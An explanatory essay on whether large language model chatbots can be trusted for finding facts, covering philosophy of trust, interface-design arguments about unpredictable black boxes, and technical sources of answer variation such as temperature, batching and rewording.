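# Can large language models be trusted as interfaces to knowledge?

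## What does it take to trust a tool for finding things out?

An interface to knowledge is a tool people use to ask questions and get information, such as a library catalogue or a search engine. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many people have used chatbots for the same purpose. A chatbot holds a typed conversation and writes its own answers using a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of human text how to continue a piece of writing. Whether such a tool deserves trust depends partly on how it works and partly on what trust is, which philosophers were debating long before chatbots existed.

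### One question, three tools

Suppose someone wants to know what year the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, opened. The answer is 1940. The question is easy, but someone could mistakenly answer 1950, because the bridge collapsed in a wind four months after it opened and its replacement opened in 1950.

*Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (Coghlan, Chia and colleagues, 2025) describes a search engine as having four parts. A crawler finds documents on the web and adds them to a collection. An index makes it quick to find the documents that contain a given word. A ranker orders documents by likely relevance, and an interface takes the query and shows the list. Traditional rankers score a page higher if it contains the query's words often. Rare words get more weight than common ones, so "Tacoma" counts for more than "bridge". Links from other pages can also raise the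 score.

This procedure does not determine when the bridge opened, so the user has to turn the question into search terms, pick a page, read it and notice that there were two bridges. The user can also see where each page comes from and compare it with others. However, Coghlan and colleagues report that most attention goes to the top result and that few people look past the six or seven that fit on a desktop screen, so much of the choice depends on the ranking. Search engines also show answer boxes at the top of the page, though Memon and West (2024), in *Search engines post-ChatGPT*, point out that these boxes traditionally quote a source directly.

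A language model with no access to the web takes some text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software picks one of the more likely tokens, with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. After "The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened in", a good model gives "1940" a high probability and "1950" a lower one.

These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, which its makers set by training. They run the model over human writing, compare its prediction at each point with the token that comes next in the text, and adjust the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. When a model is trained on a large part of the web, its parameters come to encode a lot of information about bridges, because facts about bridges help to predict sentences about them. But unlike a database,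 the parameters contain no entry for the bridge that the model could look up.

At this stage the model only continues text, so it might follow a question with more questions. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant. People write sample conversations and rate the model's answers, and the developers adjust its parameters to make the kinds of answers the raters prefer more likely. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) recounts that OpenAI hired workers in Kenya through a subcontractor to tag offensive passages. More recently, developers have also rewarded correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

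The user gets only "1940", perhaps with a sentence about the wind, and sees no page, author or publication date. The work of choosing, reading and reconciling sources has passed to the system, and to the extent that it happened at all, it happened during training. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) describes a "source barrier" in which the user cannot easily verify the answer or estimate how far to believe it. A hallucination, meaning a false or baseless statement that a model presents as fact, looks just like a true answer.

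Memon and West describe retrieval as a process in which the system fetches pages that match the question, adds relevant text from them to the question, and has the model write an answer from the combined text. Many chatbots now work this way, and Google shows a machine-written answer, the AI Overview, above its search results. The user sees prose with links. The system has taken over the work of selecting, reading and combining sources, but the user still has to click the links to check the answer.

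A model can still misread the pages it retrieves. In November 2023 Memon and West typed "problems with abort" into an experimental Google service and got an answer that linked abortion to a fourfold risk of infection. The newspaper article behind the answer gave that figure for women who continued the pregnancy after their waters broke too early, compared with women who ended it. The same kind of mistake would produce 1950 from a page that mentions both bridges. An ordinary search engine can report that it has no match, but retrieval did not stop the AI tools of that time from answering when there was nothing to find. When asked about "Jevin's theory of social echoes", a theory that does not exist, the AI search tools Perplexity and Arc described it confidently and gave fake citations. These products have changed a great deal since, so the examples show how retrieval can fail but are not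 evidence of how often it fails now.

### Trusting and relying

People say that they trust a friend, and also that they trust a ladder. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trust from reliance, and most philosophers have started from that distinction since. Baier takes trusting someone to mean counting on their good will. She wrote, "We can still rely where we no longer trust." A shopper may go on buying from the local shop after someone has poisoned food on its shelves, because there is no other shop or because the owner's concern for profit will make him careful. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his habits and not on his good will.

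Good will has proved a shaky criterion for trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* lists the objections, including that people trust strangers without presuming good will, and that a confidence trickster relies on a victim's good will without trusting the victim. The more general idea that trust is reliance plus some further factor has held up better. The sign of trust is that failure counts as betrayal, which it does not when an alarm clock breaks.

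Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that a language model is like an alarm clock, which can be reliable, rather than a shopkeeper, who can also be trusted. An informant merits personal trust only by presenting what he or she believes to be true. Pritchard borrows a case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in which a creationist schoolteacher teaches evolution well because the job requires it. Her pupils can rely on every lesson, but would still feel betrayed if they found out that she didn't believe it. Pritchard argues that a model does not understand its own output and so cannot believe or disbelieve it, which puts it closer to a thermometer than to a liar. An article in The Conversation reaches a similar conclusion from the idea that telling someone something means giving a guarantee. A person who guesses about the rain and happens to be right has given an empty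 guarantee, and ChatGPT would have to be capable of taking responsibility for its statements to be more than reliable.

Other philosophers think this view of trust is too narrow. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), Nguyen describes a second kind of trust, which is relying on something and no longer asking whether it will hold. Someone who tests each step across a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground without trusting it, but the same person trusts a pavement without thinking about it. People also trust climbing ropes, online calendars and search engines in this way. This notion seems more useful for a tool that answers questions, because it identifies when the user stops checking. But it describes what people do without justifying it. Tallant also holds that people really do trust objects, but warns against it in the title of *You can trust the ladder, but you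 shouldn’t*. Magnus thinks that belief in a chatbot's output should rest on reflection, which an unquestioning attitude rules out.

### A machine without regard for truth

A harsher charge is that language models produce text without regard for truth. The philosopher Michael Townsen Hicks and two colleagues at the University of Glasgow made this charge in 2024, calling the text "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech whose author does not care whether it is true, whereas a liar says what they believe to be false.

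Hicks and colleagues argue that chatbots produce what they call soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth, whether or not they have intentions. If a chatbot has no intentions, it cannot intend to convey truths. If it has some, its design directs them at producing text that reads as though a person wrote it, and true sentences come out because they are often likely ones. Hard bullshit requires an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to. Hicks and colleagues suspect that chatbots produce this as well, but they grant that the claim depends on disputed views about what an intention is. They also object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests a perceiver who occasionally misperceives, when the same process produces both the true answers and the false ones.

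The argument by cases is hard to fault, but it shows less than the word suggests. A thermometer has no regard for truth either, yet it gives the temperature because people built and tested it to do so. A tool's indifference to truth therefore rules out trusting it in Baier's sense, but people may still be able to rely on it. The claim about design also fits the first stage of training better than the later ones, because developers who reward correct answers put some regard for truth into the process, whether or not the program itself has any.

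Magnus would not accept this, because he thinks a chatbot has a model of discourse but no model of the world, and that later training only adjusts its weights. A model that Kenneth Li and collaborators trained only on written records of Othello games is a difficult case for this view, because they found evidence that it represents the board internally. Magnus replies that a chatbot's training text also includes chatter about Othello and criticism of Shakespeare's play, so any representation of the board is part of its model of discourse, and other text can distort it. This reply concedes a good deal, since a representation of the board inside a model of discourse is still a representation of the board. The remaining question is how dependable it is.

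If Pritchard is right about what reliance requires, even a dependable tool may not deserve trust. A parachute that opens 99 times in 100, but nearly fails each time because of a flaw, is statistically reliable, yet nobody should jump with it. Knowledge similarly requires that a belief could not easily have been false, a condition epistemologists call safety. Someone who infers from the long odds that their lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but they do not know it until they read the result in, say, a respected newspaper. A language model can easily produce a falsehood where nobody expects one, so believing something merely because the model wrote it does not amount to knowledge, however accurate the model is on average.

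Pritchard's argument is weak because it judges the source as a whole, when safety presumably varies with the question. A model may well give 1940 for the famous Tacoma collapse under any wording, but its answer for the opening year of a village footbridge is more likely to change with the wording. The user has no way of telling which sort of question he or she has asked. Pritchard does allow that a user who checks the answer against independent evidence can come to know it.

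### Judging a source one cannot check

Often, though, people ask because they cannot judge the answer themselves. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, studied this problem for a novice who hears two human experts disagree. Five kinds of evidence may help: how the experts argue, whether other experts agree, what credentials and ratings they have, what interests might bias them, and their track record. Some of this evidence can mislead. A quick, smooth reply may reflect coaching rather than mastery, and agreement adds little when it comes from followers repeating what their guru said.

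Both warnings apply even more strongly to chatbots. People who write like physicists tend to know some physics, but Magnus observes that this connection doesn't hold for a model that has learned to imitate expert prose. Asking several chatbots helps little, probably because they have learned from much of the same text. It is also unsafe to test a chatbot on what one already knows and then trust it on the rest. In 2023, ChatGPT could give Magnus a good account of inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, and then go badly wrong on the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a closely related but obscure idea. In one exchange, it said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis.

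The last of the five, the track record, looks the most promising, since researchers can put thousands of questions to a model and count its errors. Magnus objects that error rates depend on the chatbot, the version, the topic and the wording. This is a good objection to giving a single error rate for all chatbots, but it has less force against a rate measured for a named model on a stated kind of question.

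In one of Goldman's examples, a driver rests in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. A user who cannot tell whether a chatbot has just fetched a page or is writing from its parameters is like the driver with his eyes closed.

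### When reliance is appropriate

For practical purposes the question is then which answers a user accepts. Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. With the bridge, there are four possibilities:

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right (1940)** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance: a true answer goes to waste |
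| **Answer is wrong (1950)** | Overreliance: the user now believes a falsehood | Appropriate reliance |

People can be harmed by trusting a tool too much or too little. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* gives wrong diagnoses and bad legal advice as examples of what people may act on, and mentions a study whose results may indicate that doctors resist ChatGPT's reasoning even when it is correct.

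The table is a simplification, since answers can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes. The paper also defines overreliance more broadly, as relying on models "beyond their warranted capabilities", which describes a habit rather than the response to a single answer that the table classifies. The difference matters when a tool is usually right. If a model gets 90 questions in 100 right, a user who accepts everything lands in an appropriate cell 90 times without using any judgement. A more careful user who rejects eight of the ten wrong answers, but also twelve of the right ones, does so only 86 times. The careful user scores lower by this count but ends up with two false beliefs instead of ten, which is the better record if the questions are about drug doses.

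### Three separate complaints

Critics of using language models as interfaces to knowledge tend to make three complaints together, though each needs separate evidence and a separate fix.

One obstacle to trusting a tool is that users cannot predict what it will answer, or whether a slight rewording would change the answer. They can test this by asking the same thing many times.

A model is also a black box to its users, who can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it works. Its makers keep many details secret, and Magnus adds that a user who knew them all would still not know how likely an answer is to be true.

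The remaining complaint is about presentation. Memon and West worry that confident, authoritative prose makes an answer seem more credible than a list of links, even when the answer is less reliable.

These faults can occur separately. Few people could explain a pocket calculator's circuits, but it is predictable and its display isn't misleading. Nobody can predict how a die will land, even though it rolls in full view. A chatbot that gave 1950 every time, in the same confident sentence, would be predictable but would mislead everyone who asked about the first bridge.

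## Why might an unpredictable black box be a bad interface?

Maneesh Agrawala, a computer scientist at Stanford University, thinks that a tool can do excellent work and still be terrible to use. He made the case in a 2023 essay on Substack, mainly about programs that turn a typed description into a picture. By the time of a 2025 talk, *Unpredictable Black Boxes are Terrible Interfaces*, he was applying it to text, video and code as well. The argument runs roughly as follows:

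1. People work a tool by predicting what a given input will do.
2. To predict this they need a conceptual model, meaning a picture of how the tool works.
3. A generative AI system gives them no conceptual model, or leaves them with a wrong one that they have borrowed from dealing with other people.
4. They therefore cannot predict the output, and fall back on trial and error.
5. A tool that people can work only by trial and error is a terrible interface.

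Agrawala adds that these systems will stay terrible until users can predict how the input affects the output. He partly blames the ambiguity of natural language and the lack of shared meanings between model and user.

### Two dials and one cooling unit

The premise about conceptual models comes from the psychologist Don Norman, whose *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013) describes a conceptual model as a simplified explanation that need not be accurate so long as it is useful. There are no folders inside a computer, for example, but thinking of folders helps people find their files. It is easy to see how scissors work, since the holes fit fingers and moving the handles moves the blades. Norman's digital watch had five buttons and no hint of what any of them did, so he had to keep going back to the manual. Wattenberger, in *Why Chatbots Are Not the Future*, similarly complains that a chatbot's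 empty text box gives no clue to what the chatbot knows or how to ask.

Norman's old refrigerator was worse than the watch because its controls looked clear. One cooling unit with one thermostat cooled both the freezer and the fresh food compartment. One dial set the thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments. But each dial was named after a compartment, so anyone would assume that each compartment had its own cooling unit.

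Suppose the refrigerator produces 100 units of cold and sends 70 to the freezer and 30 to the fresh food. The fresh food is fine, but the freezer needs only 60. The owner turns down the freezer dial, which really controls the total, until the freezer gets 60. The total is now about 86, so the fresh food's 30% share falls to 26 and the milk gets warm. Turning up the other dial brings the fresh food back to 30 but reduces the freezer to 56. The owner should have changed both dials together, cutting the total to 90 and sending a third of it to the fresh food. Someone with the correct model of the controls could work this out, but an owner with the wrong model keeps readjusting the dials, and the manual says to wait 24 hours after each adjustment.

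The software design website Essence of Software objects that Norman has misdiagnosed his own refrigerator. If a false model were the problem, the manufacturer could fix it by relabelling the dials "overall coldness" and "fridge/freezer ratio". But setting the temperature would still be about as hard, because the refrigerator lacks suitable controls. A thermostat is a better example of a false model doing harm. Many people turn it to the maximum in the false belief that this warms a room faster, and they use it better once they learn that it only sets the temperature at which the heating stops. Norman partly concedes the point about the refrigerator. He was convinced that he knew the correct model, but he still couldn't set the temperature because he couldn't find out which dial did what.

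A language model seems closer to the refrigerator than to the thermostat. A user who learns that it computes probabilities for the next token has a correct model, but still can't tell whether it will give 1940 or 1950 as the year the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) aims to give people a minimal correct account, but its most practical advice, to ask which concrete tasks a particular system can reliably perform, has little to do with the mechanism. Norman's definition of a conceptual model is broad enough to include this kind of knowledge, which may be only a rough idea of what the tool does well and badly. So the second premise is plausible, but it requires much less than seeing inside the black box.

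### Getting the picture one wants

Agrawala's main example is a picture generator in which small changes of wording alter the whole picture. Suppose someone asks for a living room with a red sofa and likes everything but the colour. They change "red" to "green", and the program produces a different room, with new windows and another sofa. The program computed every part of the picture from the whole description, so changing that one word affected more than the sofa. The refrigerator's controls posed a similar problem, but here every word can affect every part of the picture. The example is dated, because newer generators can often recolour a sofa and leave the room as it was, but people still rewrite prompts without knowing what they will get.

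*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2024), which Agrawala co-wrote, gives a fuller theory of why prompting is hard. Earlier design research had described a "gulf of execution" between what a user intends and the actions a system allows, and a "gulf of evaluation" between what the system displays and what the user can make of it. Language models narrow the gulf of execution because the user can just say what they want. But the user still has to work out what they want in enough detail to say it. Designers of ordinary software could mostly assume that users had already done this. The paper uses the term "gulf of envisioning" for the distance between a vague goal and a prompt written with a good result in mind, and divides it into three gaps.

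Its running example is a retirement toast for a friend called Taylor. The capability gap is not knowing how to turn the goal into a task the model can carry out. A good toast involves choices about what to include and in what order, and people who can write one often can't explain how they do it. The instruction gap is not knowing how to word the request to get the desired effect, such as whether to ask for something "heartfelt" or tell the model to act as a best friend. The intentionality gap appears once the model has written the toast. A user who skipped the planning has no clear idea of what the toast should be about, so they find it hard to judge whether it is good or whether the model could do better. They may also become attached to the first version and make only small changes to it.

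Agrawala bases this theory on cognitive science and illustrates it by analysing existing products. Evidence that people do struggle comes from a separate study, *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023), in which people without AI expertise used a tool to design a chatbot by writing prompts. They tried ideas as they occurred to them instead of testing systematically, and drew general lessons from too few attempts. They also expected the chatbot to take instructions the way a person would, which supports Agrawala's claim about borrowed models.

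Some of this difficulty was specific to earlier models. *Model Behavior Specification by Leveraging LLM Self-Playing and Self-Improving* (2025) explains that words in a prompt used to steer the output strongly even in negative instructions, so telling a model to avoid a subject could make it bring the subject up. Training on human feedback has reduced this problem, but getting a model to avoid something was still difficult in 2025. It is also unclear how much the exact wording matters. *Substance Beats Style*, on beginners who use language models to write code, found that the amount of information in a prompt predicted success, while a poor grasp of technical vocabulary was only correlated with failure. Students got stuck making trivial edits when the prompt lacked information the model needed. If the same holds for ordinary questions, a workable rule for users is to add missing information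 before adjusting the phrasing.

### The quarrel of 1997

Designers had much the same argument 25 years before ChatGPT, when Shneiderman and Maes (1997), in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, debated whether people should control software themselves or delegate to it. Ben Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which users point at what they want, see the effect at once and can undo it. His FilmFinder showed 1,500 films as dots arranged by year and popularity, and users could drag a slider for length to hide the longer films. He argued that users who can see what a system is doing and predict what it will do next will feel in control and take responsibility for the outcome.

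Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Lab, was building software agents, programs that learn a user's interests and act on the user's behalf. She argued that the web was too large, disorderly and changeable for anyone to lay out on a screen, and that most of its new users had no training. She also argued that people delegate when they have too much to do, and said that even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she still wouldn't fix it.

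Shneiderman's best reply came from an accident that showed people still need a conceptual model of a device when they delegate a task to it. During one of the debates, a colleague took photographs with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and nearly all of them came out blurred. The colleague didn't know that the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, which had been the background poster.

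By the end of the debate, Shneiderman and Maes were closer than its title suggests. Shneiderman accepted automation "below the table", as when a car engine adjusts itself while the pedal still does what the driver expects. Maes wanted users to understand what an agent does and its limits, and to be able to bypass it. She also thought it would be very hard to build agents that are always right, so she had confined her work to tasks where mistakes do little harm, as when an agent suggests the wrong web page and wastes a few seconds.

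Shneiderman misjudged where interfaces were going. He said natural language interaction had not been a success and human conversation was a poor model for design, but chatbots have since become one of the most popular kinds of software. However, chatbots have trouble meeting Maes's conditions too, because their limits are hard to make out and people ask them about medicines as well as films. In *Direct manipulation*, part of a retrospective on the Xerox Star, an early office computer, Johnson and Roberts expected direct manipulation to make people think of their machines as tools, and natural language to make people think of them as assistants or coworkers. Agrawala's worry about borrowed models follows from this, since people who think of a machine as a coworker make assumptions about it that they would not make about a slider.

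### People are unpredictable too

Agrawala grants that librarians are also black boxes whose answers nobody can predict exactly, and that asking one is still a good way to find things out. He argues that this works because people share common ground, a stock of knowledge and meanings that each can assume the other has, and because they repair misunderstandings as they go. If someone asks for a book on Mercury, the librarian can ask whether they mean the planet, the metal or the god, and a puzzled look from either person shows that something has gone wrong.

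Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, call this process grounding. People in conversation use questions, answers and acknowledgements to make sure they have understood each other well enough to continue. Earlier research cited in the paper found that language models did this far less than humans and tended to continue as if common ground already existed. The difference is serious, but it is one of degree, and developers can narrow it by training models to ask questions.

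Users' wrong ideas may not all come from dealing with people. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites an earlier study of an assistant for finding information, which found that users commonly expected it to follow rigid rules, like a database lookup. In *Squish Meets Structure*, Appleton (2023) thinks that designers encourage this by giving language models the same kinds of interface as predictable software. Users may check a chatbot's answers too little if they expect it to admit when it is unsure, as a person might, or to give the same answer whenever they ask the same question, as a database would.

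### From pictures to facts

The argument needs further revision to apply to knowledge as well as pictures. Someone who asks for a picture usually has in mind what they want the tool to produce, but someone who asks when a bridge opened doesn't know the answer and would have no reason to ask if they could predict it. Encyclopedia readers can't predict what an entry will say either, and nobody considers that a design fault. The first premise, taken literally, is therefore false for tools that answer questions.

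The user does need to foresee when an answer is likely to be wrong. The argument still works when limited to predicting errors, and some evidence supports it. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* cites an experiment in which players who judged an AI partner's abilities more accurately won more often, and another in which people made worse decisions when they were mistaken about where an AI goes wrong. Neither experiment involved looking up facts, but there is no obvious reason the result would reverse there.

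The gulf of envisioning also depends on the question. A user who wants the year of the bridge hardly has to plan the task or worry about phrasing, so the capability and instruction gaps nearly disappear. Both gaps return with a question like "What should I know before I take this medicine?", because a good answer depends on what else the user takes and whether they thought to mention it. The intentionality gap remains in both cases because the user has nothing of their own to check the answer against.

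Trial and error is a much worse fallback for facts than for pictures. It works for pictures, if slowly, because the user can see whether each attempt will do, but a wrong date looks just like a right one. Repeating the question sometimes exposes an error. Appleton shows ChatGPT in 2023 answering a joke question about the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot. It gave the record to George, in 12 hours and 10 minutes, a few minutes later to Yannick, in 6 hours and 57 minutes, and then to Chris, in 10 hours and 57 minutes. Anyone who asks three times can tell that something is wrong, but most people ask once, and a chatbot can also repeat the same mistake every time.

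Fluent prose makes mistakes harder to catch. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), which had people evaluate models' answers over three rounds, concludes that errors become harder to identify the more the language resembles understanding. In a pilot for their experiment, Zheng and colleagues gave 21 people recommendations with planted mistakes. Six noticed a recommendation that broke a requirement they had been given, but only one noticed a factual error that contradicted the supporting source. The pilot was small, but its result is discouraging for anyone who hopes users will catch false statements by reading carefully.

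The revised argument sets a more attainable standard than Agrawala's original, because users need only a fair idea of which answers to check and don't have to predict what a model will write. A rule such as "good on famous subjects, worse on obscure ones" may help them somewhat. The system might help too, since Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that most models they tested could predict their own success better than chance, though all were overconfident. And where mistakes do little harm, as in Maes's examples, an unpredictable tool can still be a good one. "Terrible" seems too strong for a chatbot that helps someone remember the name of a film, but fair for one that answers a question about doses in the same tone whether it is right or wrong.

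### What might help

Agrawala's remedies aim to give AI systems some of what makes people and ordinary software manageable. The simplest is turn-taking, in which the user responds to a result and the system builds on what came before. Every chatbot already works this way, so users can correct a misunderstanding if they notice it.

A system can also ask clarifying questions before it answers. If a user asks when "the Tacoma bridge" opened, it can ask whether they mean the one that collapsed or its replacement. Zheng and colleagues report that assistants increasingly do this, citing documentation from OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. They then tested how answering these questions affects users.

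Their experiment had 180 participants, who each dealt with three everyday decisions from a set of six, such as choosing earbuds or planning a night in New York. Half got a recommendation straight away, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences. Every recommendation covered three points, and participants had already read a firm requirement for each. Of the three recommendations a participant received, one met all the requirements and the other two each broke one. In the smart lock scenario, for example, the lock had to be in place within a week. The assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install it personally, then recommend a lock that suited the answer but took two weeks to arrive.

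| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All four differences were statistically significant. As intended, the questions made participants feel better understood and led them to ask for fewer changes on grounds of taste. But acceptance rose about as much for faulty recommendations as for correct ones, so participants became more willing to accept recommendations without getting better at recognizing faulty ones. The effect was strongest on points the assistant had asked about. Among participants who had answered questions, 60% accepted a recommendation with a mistake on a point they had discussed, compared with 43% when the mistake was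 elsewhere. They rated their trust in the assistant about the same as the other group did, so a survey about trust would not have detected the change.

The experiment has limits. Participants sent a prewritten request and didn't have to live with their choices, and some may have rejected a correct recommendation because they didn't like it. The experiment also can't separate the effect of being asked a question from the effect of getting an answer that fits one's preferences, though real assistants deliver both together. Still, the result counts somewhat against Agrawala's proposal, because a clarifying question fixes the misunderstanding it addresses but can leave the user less alert to the mistakes that remain. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants show which requirements they have checked, and run extra checks on the parts they asked the user about.

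Inputs other than words avoid some of the ambiguity of language. A sketch shows where the sofa should go better than a sentence does. Many current assistants accept photographs and speech, though speech is still language, so it adds convenience more than it reduces ambiguity. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) at Harvard describes a more unusual control in TalkTuner, a prototype by Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg. It displays the chatbot's model of its user, including demographic traits, and has sliders for changing it. Users can move a slider and see how the answers change, which is the kind of experiment that Norman's refrigerator made difficult.

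Small incremental edits bring back another feature of direct manipulation. If a change to one part leaves the rest alone, the user can predict most of the result. Some assistants now let users select a passage of a draft or an area of a picture and ask for a change only there. This is more useful for writing a toast than for looking up a fact, because tidying a sentence doesn't make it more likely to be true.

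Agrawala's last proposal is to have the model write code as an intermediate step, so that the user can read and edit the program that produces the result. Many assistants already write and run programs to do calculations. Suppose someone asks how long the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge stood. If the model answers directly with a number of days, the user can only accept or reject it. If it writes a short program instead, theKEY inputs are two dates, 1 July 1940 and 7 November 1940, which the program subtracts to get 129 days. Given the same dates, the program will return the same number every time. A user who can read it can see which facts the answer depends on, correct a date and run it again. But the dates still come from the model or from a page it has retrieved, and if one of them is wrong, the answer will be wrong too.

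## How much do a model's answers vary, and why?

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question for three reasons. The software chooses words partly at random, the servers round numbers differently depending on how busy they are, and people seldom ask a question in exactly the same words. Engineers know how to remove the first two causes, though doing so has drawbacks, but they have no comparable fix for differences in wording.

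### Choosing words at random

Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened in" and gives "1940" a probability of 80% and "1950" 20%. If the software picks between them at random with those probabilities, about one user in five will read that the bridge opened in 1950.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power of 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. At a temperature of 0.5, for instance, it squares them, so probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.64 and 0.04, which rescale to about 94% and 6%.

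| Temperature | Chance of "1940" | Chance of "1950" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 6% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the most probable token instead. This makes answers more consistent but no more accurate. If the model had given the wrong year, 1950, a probability of 60% and the right year 40%, everyone would get the wrong year at temperature zero, while two users in five would get the right one at temperature 1.

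One draw can also change the rest of an answer. Once "1950" is in the sentence, the most likely continuation may well be about the replacement bridge.

Chatbot users normally can't change the model's temperature. Developers who reach a model through its programming interface often can, but *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do not offer the setting.

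### What remains at temperature zero

The same prompt often produces different text even with the randomness switched off. Horace He and others at the AI company Thinking Machines explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published on the company's research blog, *Connectionism*, in September 2025.

The problem starts with rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits for each number, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ (a 1 followed by 20 zeros) and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model adds long lists of numbers for every token, so changing the order can slightly change the probabilities.

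Many programmers thought they knew why the order changed. The chips run many calculations at once, and these might finish in a different order each time. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, had believed this too, but found the article's case against it convincing. When a model computes a token, there is usually no addition whose order depends on which calculation finishes first. The order changes because of other people's requests:

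1. A server collects requests from several users and processes them together in a batch.
2. The size of the batch depends on how many people are using the service at that moment.
3. The software splits long sums into pieces, and it splits them differently for different batch sizes, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains.
4. A different split means a different order of additions, and so slightly different rounding.
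5. If two tokens are almost tied, the rounding can decide which one comes out on top, and the text then continues differently.

Thinking Machines ran one prompt 1,000 times under identical conditions and got 80 different texts, according to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026). The company then rewrote the three operations that are sensitive to batch size, so that they add numbers in the same order however busy the server is. Techzine lists these operations as matrix multiplication, attention and a rescaling step called RMSNorm. After the change, all 1,000 texts matched. Thinking Machines released its code, and LMSYS has built the method into SGLang, a program for running language models. The method slows the model down because the software can no longer split up the work in some of the ways that made it fast. Morph puts the overhead at about 34%.

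The figure of 80 is less alarming than it sounds, because two texts count as different if one has "in July 1940" where the other has "on 1 July 1940". Rounding can change a fact only when the model gives two alternatives almost the same probability. If it gives 1940 a much higher probability than 1950, no plausible rounding error will reverse their order. So batching matters a good deal to engineers who need to reproduce a result exactly, and probably much less to someone looking up a date. Random sampling is the greater risk for that person, since at temperature 1 a token that the model gives a 20% probability is chosen about one time in five.

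### The same question in other words

If a provider ran its model at temperature zero with the rounding fixed, everyone who typed the same characters would get the same answer, but two people who worded the question differently might not. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, University of Maryland, 2026) measured how often this happens in 13 models on four sets of questions: short factual questions (SimpleQA), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), school arithmetic problems (GSM8K) and harder mathematics (MATH-500).

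The Maryland team had GPT-4.1 mini reword each question by changing its structure or tone, and discarded versions that shared too many words with the original. They then had to check that the meaning had survived. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, warn that software for comparing sentences can rate "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as very similar. Both teams therefore used a program that tests whether the original and reworded versions logically imply each other, along with a language model as judge. In the Maryland study, people also checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the programs on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the set.

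The team counted correct answers in several ways. To illustrate, suppose a model is asked three questions about the bridge, each worded in four ways.

| Question | Correct answers out of 4 | Right at least once? | Right every time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did it open? | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Who designed it? | 3 | Yes | No |
| How long was its main span? | 1 | Yes | No |
| **All three** | 8 of 12 (67%) | 100% | 33% |

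The same twelve answers can be scored as 67%, 100% or 33%. An ordinary benchmark uses one wording per question, so it estimates only the 67% figure.

In the Maryland tests, changing the wording usually moved average accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points, and never by more than 7.3. Results on individual questions were much less stable. The researchers labelled each answer as correct, incorrect or, on the factual sets, not attempted, and compared the label for the original wording with the most common label across the rewordings. The two labels differed for as many as 23% of questions. Average accuracy can hide these changes when a model gains as many correct answers as it loses. On the misconception questions, Qwen 3 1.7B, one of the smaller models, got 16.9% right both in the original wording and by majority vote across the rewordings, yet the label changed on 23% of the questions.

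The 23% comes from the smallest Qwen 3 models and includes questions on which a model switched between a wrong answer and no answer. For GPT-4.1, the strongest OpenAI model in the study, the figure ranged from 3% on school arithmetic to 14% on short factual questions. When the team kept only the arithmetic rewordings that a second, stronger judge also accepted, GPT-4.1's figure fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, which suggests that some of the original rewordings had changed the problem. The team also reached the GPT models over the internet, so batching may have caused some of the differences that the study attributes to wording.

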